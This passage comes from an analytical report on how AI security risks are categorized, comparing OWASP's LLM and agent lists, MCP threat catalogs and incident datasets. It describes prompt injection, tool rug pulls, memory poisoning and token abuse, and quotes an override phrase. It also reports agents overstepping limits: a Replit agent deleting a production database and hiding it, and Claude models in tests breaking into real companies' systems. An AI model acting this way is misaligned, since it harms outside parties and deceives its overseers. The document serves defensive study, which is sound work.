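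Auditors have a similar need for fixed categories. The insurer AIUC offers up to $50 million of liability cover for AI agents and ties it to an audit, AIUC-1. NIST says that its guidance is voluntary and that AI 100-2 creates no legal requirement. Yet when Vassilev presented the 2025 edition, he said one benefit of the new index was that it would help industry build products to check compliance. An auditor can be more precise in a report by citing NISTAML.015 instead of "prompt injection", but can't determine from the number how much protection is enough.

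For the lethal trifecta, Leung and colleagues recommend changing the system before buying insurance. An insurer could ask which of the three conditions an assistant meets and offer cover only if the company removes one. In the brochure example, the company could stop the assistant from sending data to outside addresses. The hidden instruction would still reach the model, but the salary files would stay inside the company.

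## Agents and a second Top 10 list

The brochure could do harm only because the assistant searched the company's files and sent data out by itself. OWASP's first LLM list mostly dealt with single exchanges, in which a model receives text and produces an answer that a program or a person acts on. A developer can check both the input and the answer. An agent repeats this cycle many times, and each answer becomes part of the next input. It may also keep notes between sessions, hand work to other agents, and hold access tokens for the systems it uses.

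The 2025 edition put most of this under Excessive Agency, where the main advice is to reduce what the application may do. That advice doesn't cover every attack. In one attack on Google's Gemini, an attacker plants text that Gemini saves to its long-term memory, and the false content affects its answers weeks later. Gemini needs no extra permission for this, and a check on the day of the attack might find nothing wrong with its output. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) says the project had already discussed excessive agency but felt it had to go deeper into the security of agents.

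### How OWASP made the agent list

The three lead OWASP's work on agents. The first publication from that work, in February 2025, was a catalog of agentic threats, and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications followed on December 9. OWASP's press release (2025) credits more than 100 contributors and over a year of work, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention hundreds of contributors. The review board included Apostol Vassilev and Hyrum Anderson, who had both worked on NIST's taxonomy of attacks. Banks, Airbus and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre took part in a public consultation.

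Neither announcement explains how the group chose or ordered the ten entries. The name of the top entry also differs between them. It is "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in the press release and "Agent Goal Hijack" in the leaders' article. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides from the following month, uses both names.

The last column of this table gives the closest entry in the 2025 LLM list. The matches are approximate.

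| Agent list | What goes wrong | Closest LLM entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text replaces the agent's task with the attacker's | Prompt Injection |
| 2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully, such as deleting valid records as "old items" | Excessive Agency |
| 3. Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits authority that nobody meant it to have | Excessive Agency, in part |
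| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, prompt or other agent that it loads while running is malicious | Supply Chain |
| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | Improper Output Handling |
| 6. Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in stored notes or documents steers later tasks | Data and Model Poisoning, or Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
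| 8. Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents | None |
| 9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds convincing | Misinformation, in part |
| 10. Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | None |

On this reading, seven of the ten agentic entries restate LLM entries in a new setting. According to Fidelis Security, OWASP presents Tool Misuse as the agentic evolution of Excessive Agency.

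Using agents sometimes changes how a risk must be fixed. In Sotiropoulos's example of Identity and Privilege Abuse, a programming assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a site that stores code. When the assistant hands a task to a less trusted agent, it passes the token along, and an attacker gets the second agent to make a private repository public. This can happen even if the company chose each agent's permissions carefully, so it also needs tokens that work for only one task. Agents make less difference to Unexpected Code Execution. In the example for that risk, an early agent called Auto-GPT read a web page and followed an instruction to download and run a script, which let the attacker escape the agent's isolated environment. This is similar to the LangChain flaw that led to Insecure Output Handling in 2023.

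The entries without a match are the most interesting. For Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, Sotiropoulos describes an attacker who registers a fake agent with a copied description, so that other agents send it their instructions. Cascading Failures can happen without an attacker, as when a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack and the agents that rely on it shut down parts of the company's own network. Rogue Agents brings back much of what OWASP's volunteers dropped in 2023 when they removed inadequate AI alignment from the first draft. Its example is a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a production database and, according to Replit's chief executive, "hid it and lied about it".

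Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident for only six of the ten entries, though they write that the ten "are not theoretical risks". The entries without one include inter-agent communication and cascading failures. At least one of the six incidents was a demonstration. Their example for the top entry is EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, and Fidelis Security reports no evidence that anyone exploited it before Microsoft fixed it.

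The agent list also mixes different kinds of entries, much as the 2023 list did. Goal hijacking is an attack, insecure communication is a weakness, a cascade is a way for harm to spread, and a rogue agent is closer to a threat. The categories overlap when people apply them to cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classified 451 recorded events using the list's categories and assigned 964 labels, an average of 2.14 per event. More than three quarters of the events got more than one label.

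This happened even though they had written a rule for every entry. For example, Tool Misuse applies only if the agent stays within its granted privileges. False content counts as memory poisoning if it is in storage and as insecure communication if someone tampers with it between agents. The rules make the labels clearer, but a single attack can still poison a memory and then misuse a tool. Kumar, HN and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, therefore use the labels as an index for finding cases and refuse to rank risks by them.

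### Component or actor

OWASP kept both lists, so it needed to tell readers which one to use. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an article from the security vendor Mend.io, the 2026 edition of the LLM list covers the model as a component inside an application. The agent list applies when the model is an actor, meaning that it uses tools, retains information from earlier sessions and affects other systems. *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026) describes the boundary as one between the model layer and the execution layer.

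A coding assistant can give advice in one task and take actions in the next. Suppose a developer downloads a package in which someone has hidden an instruction in a comment. The developer asks the assistant to explain the code, and the hidden text makes it recommend an unsafe setting, which the developer copies by hand. Later, the developer asks the same assistant to repair a failing test. It reads the same file, and the hidden text makes it run a command that sends the developer's access keys to a stranger.

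The morning's event is a Prompt Injection on the LLM list, because the model only produced text. The afternoon's event is an Agent Goal Hijack, and probably also Unexpected Code Execution, even though the package, the assistant and the underlying weakness are the same. It is also unclear whether a model must meet every condition to count as an actor. This assistant can change files but may retain no data the next day. Mend.io turns the conditions into three questions, about tools, stored state and write access, but doesn't say what to do when the answers differ.

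Each list includes material that would fit the other. Excessive Agency is about tools and permissions, but it is still on the LLM list. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems* that it rose to third place there in 2026. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation is on the agent list, although people can also trust a chatbot that has no tools. EchoLeak, the agent list's leading example, looks rather like a component failure. Kumar, HN and colleagues put it at their lowest level of autonomy because Copilot fetched the attacker's email while answering a user's request and had no continuing task of its own.

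They classify autonomy by the authority a system exercised in the event, regardless of how the product is advertised. This rule separates the morning from the afternoon quite well, but it is less useful to a security team that has to plan before anything has happened. For planning, Mend.io's advice to sort products by what they can do makes more sense. An assistant with write access would then fall under the agent list even if most developers only ask it questions. The team would still need the LLM list, because the agent list has no separate entry for leaked personal data or runaway costs.

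### Lists for protocols and skills

OWASP's two lists are already part of a larger collection. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a system for blocking harmful agent behavior, compares its own set of risks with three OWASP catalogs. By the paper's count, its set covers eight of the ten LLM entries, eight of the 17 items in OWASP's earlier catalog of agentic threats, and six of the ten agent entries. Its coverage is therefore 80, 47 or 60 percent, depending on the catalog. Memory poisoning, tool misuse and privilege abuse each appear in both agent catalogs under slightly different names.

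Other catalogs cover a single part of an agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common way to connect models to tools. An MCP server, the program that offers the tools, sends each tool's name and a plain-language description. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, so anyone who controls a description can influence the model without changing any code.

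In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) list 38 threats to this protocol. They went through its parts, from the approval dialogs users see to the servers, and asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each one. They compared the results with OWASP's two lists and MITRE's ATT&CK, and kept only threats that somebody had demonstrated in a laboratory or a real system. They then grouped the threats by type of repair.

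Shen and colleagues base their argument against the agent list on MCP-16, the "rug pull" threat. A server offers a harmless tool, the user approves it, and the server later replaces the tool's description with a malicious one. They argue that this falls under several agent entries but matches none precisely. They are right that it could lead to a hijacked goal or a misused tool. But Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities seems a reasonable entry for it, since Sotiropoulos describes that entry as covering poisoned tools and other components that change an agent's behavior while it runs.

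The longer list has the same problem. Its 38 categories are more specific than the shorter list's ten, but an attack and the lack of a defense against it can still be separate entries. MCP-16 covers the rug pull attack, and MCP-27 is "missing integrity verification", meaning that the protocol gives the user's software no way to check whether a tool has changed since its approval. That check is the missing defense against a rug pull, so the same attack fits both entries.

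Shen and colleagues also rated how specific their own catalog, MCP-38, and several others are to MCP. They rated MCP-38 "full," the agent list "medium," OWASP's LLM list "low," and both ATT&CK and NIST's risk management framework "none." They did not include MITRE ATLAS. A catalog written for one protocol will naturally score highest on this measure. The comparison shows that MCP-38 is more detailed about MCP, which is useful to somebody building an MCP server, but not that its categories are clearer or that two analysts would agree more often when using them.

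OWASP has a separate project for agent "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a task. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) argues that the project is needed because skills combine prose with programs and run with all of the agent's privileges. Three lines of text in a skill's instruction file were enough to steal a user's login keys. The entries range from Malicious Skills, which attackers make, to Poor Scanning and No Governance, which are missing controls. The seventh entry, Update Drift, recommends keeping a skill at one exact version and verifying that it has not changed, which is also the obvious defense against a rug pull.

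The document is version 0.5, dated June 2026, while the OWASP (2026) project page lists version 1.0 and a March date. A citation therefore needs both the version number and the date. *Skill or Threat?* (2026), a study of risks in skills, cites another OWASP list, a Top 10 for MCP.

These narrow catalogs can be easier to act on. The developer of a tool server learns very little from "supply chain" but can write a check for "the description changed after approval." The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* criticizes OWASP's two AI lists for lacking this kind of detail about how attacks appear, and says they are hard to turn into controls. But readers have to know whether a problem lies in a skill, a protocol or a model before they can choose the right catalog, and people usually look at a catalog because they don't know that yet.

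### An intrusion without an outside attacker

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, and it added a fourth in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes seven test runs in all. In each, a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

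The incidents took different courses:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that it belonged to the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
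- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realized that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task.

Agent Goal Hijack does not fit, because nobody had injected a prompt or poisoned a memory and the models kept to the task Anthropic had given them. Prompt Injection fits only if one reads OWASP's 2025 definition very literally, since the false statement about internet access changed the models' behavior in a way nobody intended. Other entries describe part of what happened.

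| Entry | What fits | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive Agency (LLM list) | The models had a network connection that the exercise did not need | How they treated signs that their targets were real |
| Tool Misuse and Exploitation | They used permitted tools against the wrong systems | The test had asked for a break-in and set no limits on where |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | Mythos 5 used another company's credentials | How the model reached the internet |
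| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Outside systems installed a poisoned package | The agent was the source of the package, not its victim |
| Rogue Agents | The models acted far outside the intended test range | The open connection, and the fact that they pursued no goal of their own |

Rogue Agents is probably the best single choice under Kumar, HN and colleagues' rule, which covers harmful behavior outside an agent's authorized scope. But Sotiropoulos describes rogue agents as ones that deviate from their goals, collude or copy themselves, and Anthropic found no coordination, concealment or goal beyond the exercise. The initial fault is most plainly described as a misconfigured network. Neither the 2025 LLM list nor the agent list has a separate entry for misconfiguration, though OWASP's web Top 10 does.

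The best way to classify the incidents also changed as Anthropic learned more. Anthropic's July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar drew a similar lesson for the security company Sophos. McKerchar had already described a related break-in by OpenAI's models as more about containment than about an attacker. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way.

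Its researchers showed Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the earlier context. The model judged that 79 percent came from real systems, but during the incident it had clearly made that judgment following only 1 percent of its actions. In another experiment, they replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the package and added signs that the network was real. The model's output mentioned that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, yet it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet made it abandon that route every time.

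A company that had filed the case under Excessive Agency in July would have had to refile it in September or add a label, although the events had not changed. If it had recorded the weakness, the missing control and the impact in separate fields, it could have kept the July record and added a note on the model's behavior. Even Howard and Longstaff's 1998 scheme would have needed an extension, because its chain begins with an attacker who has an objective such as money or political gain, and the attacker in this case was a program doing an exercise.

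The choice of category also affects which fix people consider. If the incidents are classed as Excessive Agency, the obvious fix is to close the network connection, which Anthropic believes would have prevented all of them. If they are classed as Rogue Agents, attention shifts to the model, where the results are less dependable. When the researchers inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and it stopped in 40 percent if the reminder came three turns earlier.

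## What recorded vulnerabilities and incidents show

Anthropic's intrusions were hard to classify partly because they were so unusual. Ordinary cases might be easier, and by 2026 there were enough of them to check whether they are. Researchers have sorted security advisories, press reports and web pages into categories of AI risk, and the most common category depends on the kind of record.

### One hundred GitHub advisories

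GitHub publishes security advisories, which are notices of vulnerabilities in software packages. Each lists the affected versions, a severity rating and the matching CWE types. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for keywords such as "gpt", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295.

The keywords also matched software with little connection to language models, so the researchers reviewed all 133 affected packages. They classified 84 as LLM-associated, meaning that the package would lose its core purpose without LLM support. Another 16 were general tools that LLM applications often use, such as vector databases, and 33 were neither. The first two groups accounted for 260 advisories, and the researchers randomly sampled 100 of these. Two of the researchers independently labeled each sampled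 advisory with one or more entries from OWASP's 2025 list, or as "miscellaneous" if none fit.

| Entry, in OWASP's order | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | 18 |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | 17 |
| 3. Supply Chain | 44 |
| 4. Data and Model Poisoning | 7 |
| 5. Improper Output Handling | 12 |
| 6. Excessive Agency | 20 |
| 7. System Prompt Leakage | 0 |
| 8. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 1 |
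| 9. Misinformation | 0 |
| 10. Unbounded Consumption | 17 |

The column adds up to 136 because 37 advisories got several labels. Seven of them got Prompt Injection, Improper Output Handling and Excessive Agency. In one of these, the three entries describe consecutive steps of the same attack. An attacker's prompt influenced the values that the model passed to a tool, weak checks let the values through, and the application sent them to a function that runs commands.

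Shifat and colleagues don't give the number of miscellaneous advisories, but their other figures show there were some. If all 63 advisories with a single label had an OWASP entry, only 73 labels would remain for the 37 advisories with several, which must have at least 74 between them. The published counts of how often each pair of entries occurs together imply 16 to 19 miscellaneous advisories, so about one advisory in six seems to have fitted none of the ten entries.

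The flaws in the code were mostly familiar, and Shifat and colleagues found no new type of weakness specific to language models. The full set of 295 advisories included 99 CWE types, and the sample included 55. Code injection was the most common in the full set, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. Deserialization turns stored or transmitted data back into program objects, and with some formats it can run an attacker's code.

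CWE-1427, which MITRE wrote for prompts built from outside data, is not among the ten most common types. At most three of the 18 advisories labeled Prompt Injection have it, whereas five have command injection (CWE-77) and four have cross-site scripting. The CWE number tends to identify the point at which text becomes a command, while the OWASP entry identifies how the attacker's text got there. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a model was involved, so finding out requires reading about each package, as the researchers did.

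### Why Supply Chain came first

Supply Chain covers 44 of the 100 advisories, which span 37 CWE types. The most frequent type is operating-system command injection, with nine advisories, followed by missing authentication, with six. The category is probably this broad because GitHub's advisories concern packages that other developers install, so for those developers all 100 flaws came from a supplier. It is more surprising that the annotators left 56 of them out of the category.

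One of the 44 advisories is about spacy-llm, a package for adding language models to text-processing software. The package fills in prompts from templates, and an attacker able to insert code into a template could run it on the server. The maintainers had to repair a code injection flaw, but for a company that uses the package, this is a supply chain problem that it fixes by installing the repaired version. The Supply Chain label is useful to the company because it points to that remedy, but it barely describes the flaw. A developer who learns that 44 percent of the advisories are supply chain risks still doesn't know what to look for in the code.

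The 44 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that attackers mostly attack through suppliers, or that OWASP should have ranked the entry first. The counts for narrower entries are easier to interpret. Excessive Agency occurs mainly with the two kinds of command injection, as one would expect if the danger lies in letting a model run commands.

The two zeros also reflect what advisories cover. An advisory applies to particular versions of a package, and a new version usually can't fix a chatbot's false answer. Application developers usually write the system prompts, not the makers of the underlying libraries. Shifat and colleagues accept that the zeros may come from limits in reporting rather than an absence of risk.

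### How far the annotators agreed

Before they discussed their differences, the two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.95. Both statistics compare the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

(p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two statistics differ in how they estimate chance.

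Suppose two people decide whether one entry applies to each of 100 advisories. Each says yes to ten, and eight of those are the same. They agree on eight yeses and 88 noes, so p_o is 0.96. In Cohen's method, p_e is how often they would agree if each answered at random but still said yes 10% of the time. Both would say yes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 and no with probability 0.9 × 0.9, so p_e is 0.82 and kappa is 0.14/0.18, or 0.78. Gwet's method gives a much lower estimate of chance agreement when one answer is far more common. For a yes-or-no question, it sets p_e at 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18, so AC1 is 0.78/0.82, or 0.95.

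These invented numbers produce almost the same pair of values as the study. Much of the agreement between the study's annotators may likewise have been agreement that an entry did not apply. In the example, the two people disagreed about four of the 12 advisories that at least one of them marked yes, so AC1 can be 0.95 even when annotators disagree about a third of such cases.

Even so, a kappa of 0.76 is respectable for categories that overlap this much. It shows that two people with detailed shared instructions can apply OWASP's entries fairly consistently. The researchers wrote those instructions themselves, so the result may not hold for two companies that have only OWASP's text. An advisory could also have several entries, so the study does not test whether people would choose the same single entry.

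### Misuse and false answers in press reports

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) divides AI threats into nine domains containing 53 narrower threats. Huwyler links each domain to kinds of loss, such as legal costs or damage to a company's reputation, so that companies can estimate the financial cost of AI failures.

Huwyler tested the scheme on 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, the public collection that Apruzzese and colleagues had searched in 2022. Misuse accounted for 81 cases (61 percent), unreliable outputs for 36 (27 percent) and supply chain for seven (5 percent). The other six domains, which include privacy, poisoning and bias, accounted for the remaining nine. In the GitHub sample, by contrast, no advisories fell under Misinformation, the OWASP entry closest to unreliable outputs, while 44 percent fell under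 Supply Chain.

The study is hard to rely on, however, because its methods and results sections contradict each other. The methods section describes incidents from 2019 to 2025 and lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures. The results section covers incidents from May 30 to November 17, 2025, and lists misuse as the most common, with a low count for biases. The abstract also refers to incidents from 2025, so the results section is probably the one to follow. Huwyler is the only author and reports no second labeler, so there is no measure of agreement between labelers.

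Huwyler presents the fact that all 133 cases fit the taxonomy as validation. But almost any case would fit a taxonomy with broad enough domains, and the misuse domain is very broad. It includes prompt injection, jailbreaking, deepfakes, disinformation, and employees' unauthorized use of AI tools. A fraudster who clones a voice and an attacker who hijacks a mail assistant both fall into it. The total of 81 misuse cases therefore doesn't show how many involved prompt injection.

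The source affects these counts too, because deepfakes of famous people attract journalists, while a company that finds its model has become less accurate has little reason to tell them. Huwyler suspects that this kind of uneven reporting explains the low counts for bias and drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes). It would also raise the shares of misuse and unreliable outputs, yet Huwyler concludes that these two dominate "operational reality". A company that used the shares to set aside money for AI losses might reserve too little for failures that go unreported.

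The database's totals also depend on whether one counts reports or incidents. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four reports per incident. If forty newspapers cover the same scandal, the database gains forty reports but only one incident. It offers optional taxonomies for labeling harms and technical causes, but most reports carry only basic details, so researchers who want categories often have to redo the labeling.

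### Prompt injections on the public web

Neither source shows how often people attempt prompt injection. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino looked for attempts by searching 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They added results from two search engines for Internet-connected machines. This produced 31,206 matches, but many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After a partly manual review, the researchers confirmed 15,387 instances of text that functioned as an instruction to a model.

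They then grouped the instances by apparent aim. Some had more than one.

| Apparent aim | Instances | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's work | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
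| Improve a reputation or ranking | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

This collection contains more than 15,000 prompt injections if they are counted by technique, but only 13 are attempts to steal information, and nine of those target only the system prompt. Many of the rest come from website owners who want to keep AI programs away from their pages. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed about 81 percent of the injections themselves, often in technical headers that browsers do not display. These owners are trying to control what visiting programs do with their work, so they are hardly attackers in the usual sense.

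The instances from Common Crawl were on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one in 87,000. Khodayari and colleagues call the practice widespread, but whether it is depends on what it is compared with. Just 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the whole collection.

To test whether the instructions worked, the researchers ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized pages containing them. Compliance reached 8 percent at most, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the input kept the page's structure, which helps a model distinguish a comment or header from the main text. The instructions were crude and most did not target a particular product, so a careful attacker who had tested an injection against one assistant could succeed much more often.

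In April 2026 Google reported a similar search of Common Crawl, in which its Gemini model classified the matches before people reviewed them. The search found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a page that tried to trap AI readers with endless text. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, but Google thought the simple example it published was unlikely to succeed. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated, and the example Google chose was a website author's experiment. Malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the underlying counts, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or several thousand.

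Both searches depend on known phrases, so they miss attackers who use other words. They also cover only the public web. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, worked through an email, which no web archive would have contained. The searches support only the conclusion that most of the recognizable prompt injections on public pages in late 2025 and early 2026 were not serious attempts at theft. Attacks on a particular company's mail or documents could have been more common or more skillful without affecting either result.

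### OWASP's round-ups

OWASP publishes its own collections of cases roughly every quarter. The spring 2025 collection, which it describes as not exhaustive, includes both attacks and research that uncovers vulnerabilities. It labels each of its 14 cases with the "OWASP Top 10 LLM Vulnerabilities Exploited" (OWASP, 2025). The labels show how difficult the categories are to apply, even for the project that wrote them.

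| Case | OWASP's labels |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in tool descriptions manipulate GPT-4.1 | Prompt Injection; Indirect Prompt Injection; Model Output Trust; Insecure Plugin Design; Insecure Third-Party Integration; Overreliance |
| An email makes Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data | Indirect Prompt Injection; Overreliance |
| A misconfigured DeepSeek database exposes over a million records | Insecure Third-Party Integration; Overreliance |
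| Researchers enter McDonald's hiring system with the password "123456" | Insufficient Authentication; Insecure Third-Party Integration |
| Criminals use AI to test stolen passwords | Overreliance |

The first case has six labels for one attack. The 14 cases have 30 labels, an average of 2.14 per case, which happens to match the average in the registry of agent incidents by Kumar, HN and colleagues. Although the 2025 edition had been out for almost eight months, OWASP used names from the 2023 list, such as Insecure Plugin Design, and others in neither edition, such as Model Output Trust.

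The category numbers can also cause classification errors. OWASP labeled the McDonald's case "LLM07: Insufficient Authentication", but LLM07 in the 2025 edition is System Prompt Leakage. An analyst who counted incidents by number would record a guessed password as a leaked system prompt.

The label Overreliance is given to 11 of the 14 cases, so it dominates this collection much as Supply Chain dominates the GitHub sample. It covers people deceived by cloned voices, an unsafe file format in Nvidia's software, and DeepSeek's transfer of South Korean users' data abroad without consent. None of the 14 has the label Sensitive Information Disclosure, although several involved actual or possible leaks of personal or internal data. None of the labels given to the Copilot case describes its harm.

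OWASP's round-up for early 2026 covers January 1 to April 11 (OWASP, 2026) and has eight incidents, according to Claw Times. OWASP mapped them to both the 2025 LLM list and the agent list. In the largest breach, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to help break into Mexican government agencies and exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. OWASP labels this breach Excessive Agency, Sensitive Information Disclosure, and Tool Misuse and Exploitation. Sensitive Information Disclosure clearly fits the stolen records. The other two labels are harder to justify, because Claude was the attackers' tool and not part of the systems they attacked, so the agencies could not have prevented the breach by reducing Claude's permissions.

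In that round-up, OWASP sees "a clear transition from theoretical risks to real-world exploitation". Eight selected cases can show only that exploitation happens, not that it has become more common. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that in at least one case, researchers found that an agent on Google's Vertex AI platform could use overly broad default permissions to reach sensitive data, which was not an attack. SC Media also reports OWASP's finding that many of the risks came from misconfigurations, excessive permissions and design flaws rather than traditional software bugs. GitHub's advisories would mostly leave out a mistake in one company's settings.

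Trends are even harder to find across several round-ups. The next one covers six selected cases, and OWASP switched to the 2026 edition's labels for the one after that. An entry on the list could appear more or less often because attackers changed their methods, the editors chose different cases, or the list itself changed. Other collections are far larger. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index, has more than 7,000 entries, each mapped to two OWASP lists and to frameworks from NIST and MITRE. That is over five times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database, which covers AI harms in general, so the two must define an incident very differently.

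### Recorded flaws and successful attacks

A flaw can be recorded without attackers ever using it. Shifat and colleagues took each advisory's severity rating from GitHub, which describes how serious a flaw would be if someone exploited it, not whether anyone has. Attackers exploited a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building LLM applications, according to Claw Times's account of OWASP's early 2026 round-up. A count of vulnerabilities would include that flaw and EchoLeak once each, although nobody is known to have exploited EchoLeak before Microsoft fixed it.

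The number of records can also grow without attackers changing what they do, for example because more researchers start looking for flaws. The GitHub study covers only disclosed vulnerabilities, so an entry may have many advisories simply because its flaws are easy to find and report.

Each kind of record also has its own gaps.

| Record | What gets in | What usually stays out |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub advisories | Reported flaws in published packages | False answers; one company's bad settings |
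| AI Incident Database | Harms that reached the press | Breaches that companies kept quiet; flaws fixed before they caused harm |
| Searches of the web | Known phrases on public pages | Emails, private files and reworded instructions |
| OWASP's round-ups | Cases that the project selected | Everything else |

A success rate requires both the number of attempts and the number of successes. The web searches record attempts but not what happened when a real assistant read the page. The other three record flaws or outcomes and almost never include an attack that failed. Suppose one assistant rejects 10,000 hidden instructions and obeys one, leaking a customer's address, while another receives only one hidden instruction and obeys it, with the same result. A database of incidents might show a single leak for each, even though the first assistant has a much better defense.

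Aviation has had this problem for longer. NASA collects voluntary reports of aviation safety problems and merges multiple reports of one event into a single record. Even so, as Kumar, HN and colleagues note, NASA states that the reports can't be used to estimate the total frequency of events or a stable trend. The reports are still useful for learning how things go wrong. Similarly, the GitHub advisories show clearly how a prompt can lead to a command being run, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

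*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that reports on agents include what the agent read from and wrote to memory, which agent delegated work to which, and how the agents communicated. With these details, an investigator could trace a leak back to a false note that someone had planted in an agent's memory weeks earlier. The reports would not show how many similar attempts had failed, unless companies also reported attacks that did no harm.

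Few prompt injections are on record, possibly because defenses stop most attempts or because victims don't notice the successful ones. Practitioners still ranked prompt injection first again in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

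## The 2026 edition: an expert vote weighed against incident data

OWASP's volunteers knew about this mismatch because, for the 2026 edition, they compared their vote with a collection of recorded incidents for the first time. The edition came out in early August 2026, but its exact date is unclear. Eric, who writes about security on the Taiwanese site iT邦幫忙, reports in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that OWASP's resource page gave the date as August 3 and the cover as August 4. A week later, the document listed its publication date as still to be decided, and OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition as the latest. Even so, OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition in the first 48 hours.

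### The corpus and the weights

The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, according to ReversingLabs. Automated classifiers identified 6,639 records with enough detail to sort, and the remaining 14 percent or so were left out. In the final ranking, the practitioners' vote counted for three quarters and the incident data for one quarter.

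The project's leaders gave the vote more weight than the incident data because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of data could wrongly override what practitioners have learned. They thought a 25 percent weight for the data was enough to move an entry "by a tier" where belief and evidence differ widely, but not enough to let imperfect data rewrite the list. These are good reasons to give the data a small weight, but they would support 15 or 35 percent equally well.

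If the classifiers mislabeled one record in twenty, about 330 records would be in the wrong category, which could easily change the order of the smaller categories. The order also depends on the mix of sources. Suppose the harm database is the AI Incident Database. At its March 2026 size, it would supply roughly 18 percent of the corpus if OWASP counted incidents, but about 70 percent if OWASP counted reports. False answers are common in that database, while the sample of 100 GitHub advisories contained none, so Misinformation's place in OWASP's data could depend on whether OWASP counted incidents or reports.

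### Which entries moved

OWASP kept the same ten subjects and renamed one. The last column combines reasons given in press and vendor accounts with inferences from the ranks.

| 2026 edition | Place in 2025 | Change | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | 1 | None | First in the vote, but outside the ten on incidents alone |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | None | Vote and incidents agree |
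| 3. Excessive Agency | 6 | Up 3 | Vote and incidents agree closely |
| 4. Supply Chain | 3 | Down 1 | Excessive Agency overtook it |
| 5. Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Down 1 | Excessive Agency overtook it |
| 6. Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Up 4 | Practitioners ranked it higher |
| 7. Misinformation | 9 | Up 2 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top of the incident data |
| 8. Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | Down 1 | Two entries overtook it and one fell below it |
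| 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Down 1 | Two entries overtook it and one fell below it |
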